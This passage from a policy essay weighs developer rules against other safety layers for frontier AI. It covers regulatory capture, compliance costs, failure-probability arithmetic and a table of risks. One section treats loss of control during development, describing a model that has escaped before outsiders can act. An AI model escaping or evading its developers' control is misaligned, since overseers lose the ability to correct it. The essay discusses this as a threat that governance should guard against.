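Without rules for developers, the public depends on companies' goodwill. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, but no regulator could have required it to, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*. Another company with the same model might have released it to everyone. The export directive two months later was a one-time measure.

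Governments might use resilience measures as an excuse to relax developers' duties, which is a reason to link the two rather than to reject resilience. A legislature could let a developer duty lapse only after an independent test had shown that the relevant defence worked. For biology, it could repeat the experiment in which disguised influenza fragments were ordered from DNA manufacturers, and keep limits on models' biological help at least until nearly all the manufacturers refused. Moving duties from developers to other firms without such a test could even make products less safe, as the model by Laufer and colleagues illustrates. A government could also use its frontier law as an excuse to refuse hospitals' requests for money.

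### Compliance costs and commercial motives

Each new layer also adds compliance costs, which burden small companies most. If these costs led start-ups to close or sell to larger rivals, more of the economy would depend on the same few models, and the layers would be more likely to fail together.

Exempting small firms from a safety requirement spares them the work of complying, but leaves gaps wherever a small firm can do serious harm. It is often better to give the work to a company that can do it once for many others. For example, a hosting company can run one misuse filter for thousands of start-ups. States could also accept a single incident report in a common format.

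Another objection is that leading developers may support safety rules because the rules would hurt cheaper competitors. Critics call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many people in the industry are sincere about safety, but that governments should not let the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, found it suspicious that American companies were asking to slow frontier development just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting their prices.

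Both may be right about the motives, but that doesn't make the rules bad. A company that would profit from a ban on unsafe brakes can still be correct that the brakes are unsafe. Companies that oppose the rules also have commercial interests, including those that sell chips for open-weight models or charge to host them. A more useful test is whether a cheaper competitor could satisfy the rule by being equally safe. A limit on how much a model can help someone make a biological weapon passes this test, because a developer of open-weight models could comply by removing the relevant knowledge. A ban on all models from one country, or on all downloadable weights above a certain size, fails because it applies no matter how safe the model is.

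Regulators can apply such a test only if they have experts of their own. In a summary of expert workshops held in 2023, Toner and Fist warned about regulatory capture and agencies' lack of capacity. OpenAI and Microsoft staff served as technical contributors to those workshops, and Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. Their involvement shows how hard it was even then to discuss frontier rules without help from the companies those rules would cover, though it doesn't discredit the conclusions. Giving CAISI more staff would therefore reduce the risk of capture and improve its tests.

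### Setting priorities

Public money and legislators' attention are limited, so a government that tries to build every layer at once may build them all badly. If the layers fail independently, multiplying their probabilities of failure can help the government choose which ones to build.

Suppose a planned biological attack has to get past three layers of protection. The first is a model's safeguards, which fail 80% of the time because attackers can use other models. The second is DNA screening, which fails 50% of the time, and the third is containing the outbreak, which fails 20% of the time. The attack then causes a catastrophe in 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 8% of cases. Halving any one of the failure rates lowers this to 4%, so the government should start with the rate that is cheapest to halve, even if another layer fails more often. If that would cost $500 million for the models, $20 million for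 screening and $5 billion for containment, screening should come first. (All these figures are invented.) Halving the same rate again may cost far more, so the government should then compare the costs again.

Shared causes of failure are an exception, and reducing them often deserves funding before improving any single layer does. In the earlier example with three safeguards, eliminating every failure except those caused by the shared flaw would still leave a 5% chance that all three failed. Halving how often the flaw occurred would cut that chance to about 2.5%, without improving any individual safeguard.

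This makes expert staff at public agencies a high priority, since so many other measures need them. Such staff are also fairly cheap. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. His estimate is $90 million a year more than the present budget, and that difference is less than a fifth of the value of the vaccine projects that the US health department ended in 2025. Hiring may be harder than finding the money, because AI companies pay these experts much more.

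Legislators' attention is harder to increase than a budget. That favours narrow duties such as DNA screening over general duties on every business that uses AI.

### Matching layers to risks

Gomes compares four kinds of safeguard (hardware, software, institutions and liability law) against five threats from open-weight models and concludes that none covers every threat. Liability, for example, gives companies a reason to be careful but does little about people with no business to protect who misuse a model. Gomes's comparison is a judgement, and so is much of the one below.

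Rules for developers are hard to replace as a safeguard against loss of control during development, because the model has already escaped by the time anyone else can act. These rules might also be enough on their own if they were much stricter than today's and outsiders could check compliance. OpenAI's undisclosed incidents and METR's findings at Anthropic are good evidence that outside examiners would help.

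Developer rules are necessary against cyberattacks as long as defenders need the extra months that a restricted release can give them. The rules are not enough on their own, because Epoch AI attacked Firefox with a model that anyone could download. Glasswing's backlog of unfixed flaws suggests that having more people write and install patches would reduce the remaining risk most.

The biological case is less certain because nobody has published a measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in dangerous biological skills. Rules for the largest developers seem necessary while other defences are this weak, but they are unlikely to be enough once open-weight models have those skills.

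Most fraud and abusive imagery does not need a frontier model. Toner and Fist observed in 2023 that many of AI's harms do not come mainly from the most advanced systems. Rules for large developers still help when the developer's own product is at fault, as with Grok's sexualised images. But banks, phone companies, app stores and payment firms can act no matter which model the offender used.

In the table, E marks entries that rest mainly on measurements or documented events, and J marks entries that rest mainly on judgement. In the last column, E means there is evidence of a gap that the layer could fill. Any claim that the layer would add more than any other is always partly a judgement.

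| Risk | Are developer rules necessary? | Could they suffice? | Other layer that adds most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control during development | Yes (J) | Possibly, if much stricter and independently checked (J) | Outside examiners with access to unreleased models (E) |
| Large-scale cyberattack | Yes, while patching is slow (J) | No (E) | Help with writing and installing patches (E) |
| Biological attack | Yes, while other defences are weak (J) | Unlikely once the skills spread (J) | Compulsory DNA screening with independent tests (E) |
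| Fraud and abusive imagery | Mostly not (J) | No (E) | Duties for banks, phone companies, app stores and payment firms (J) |
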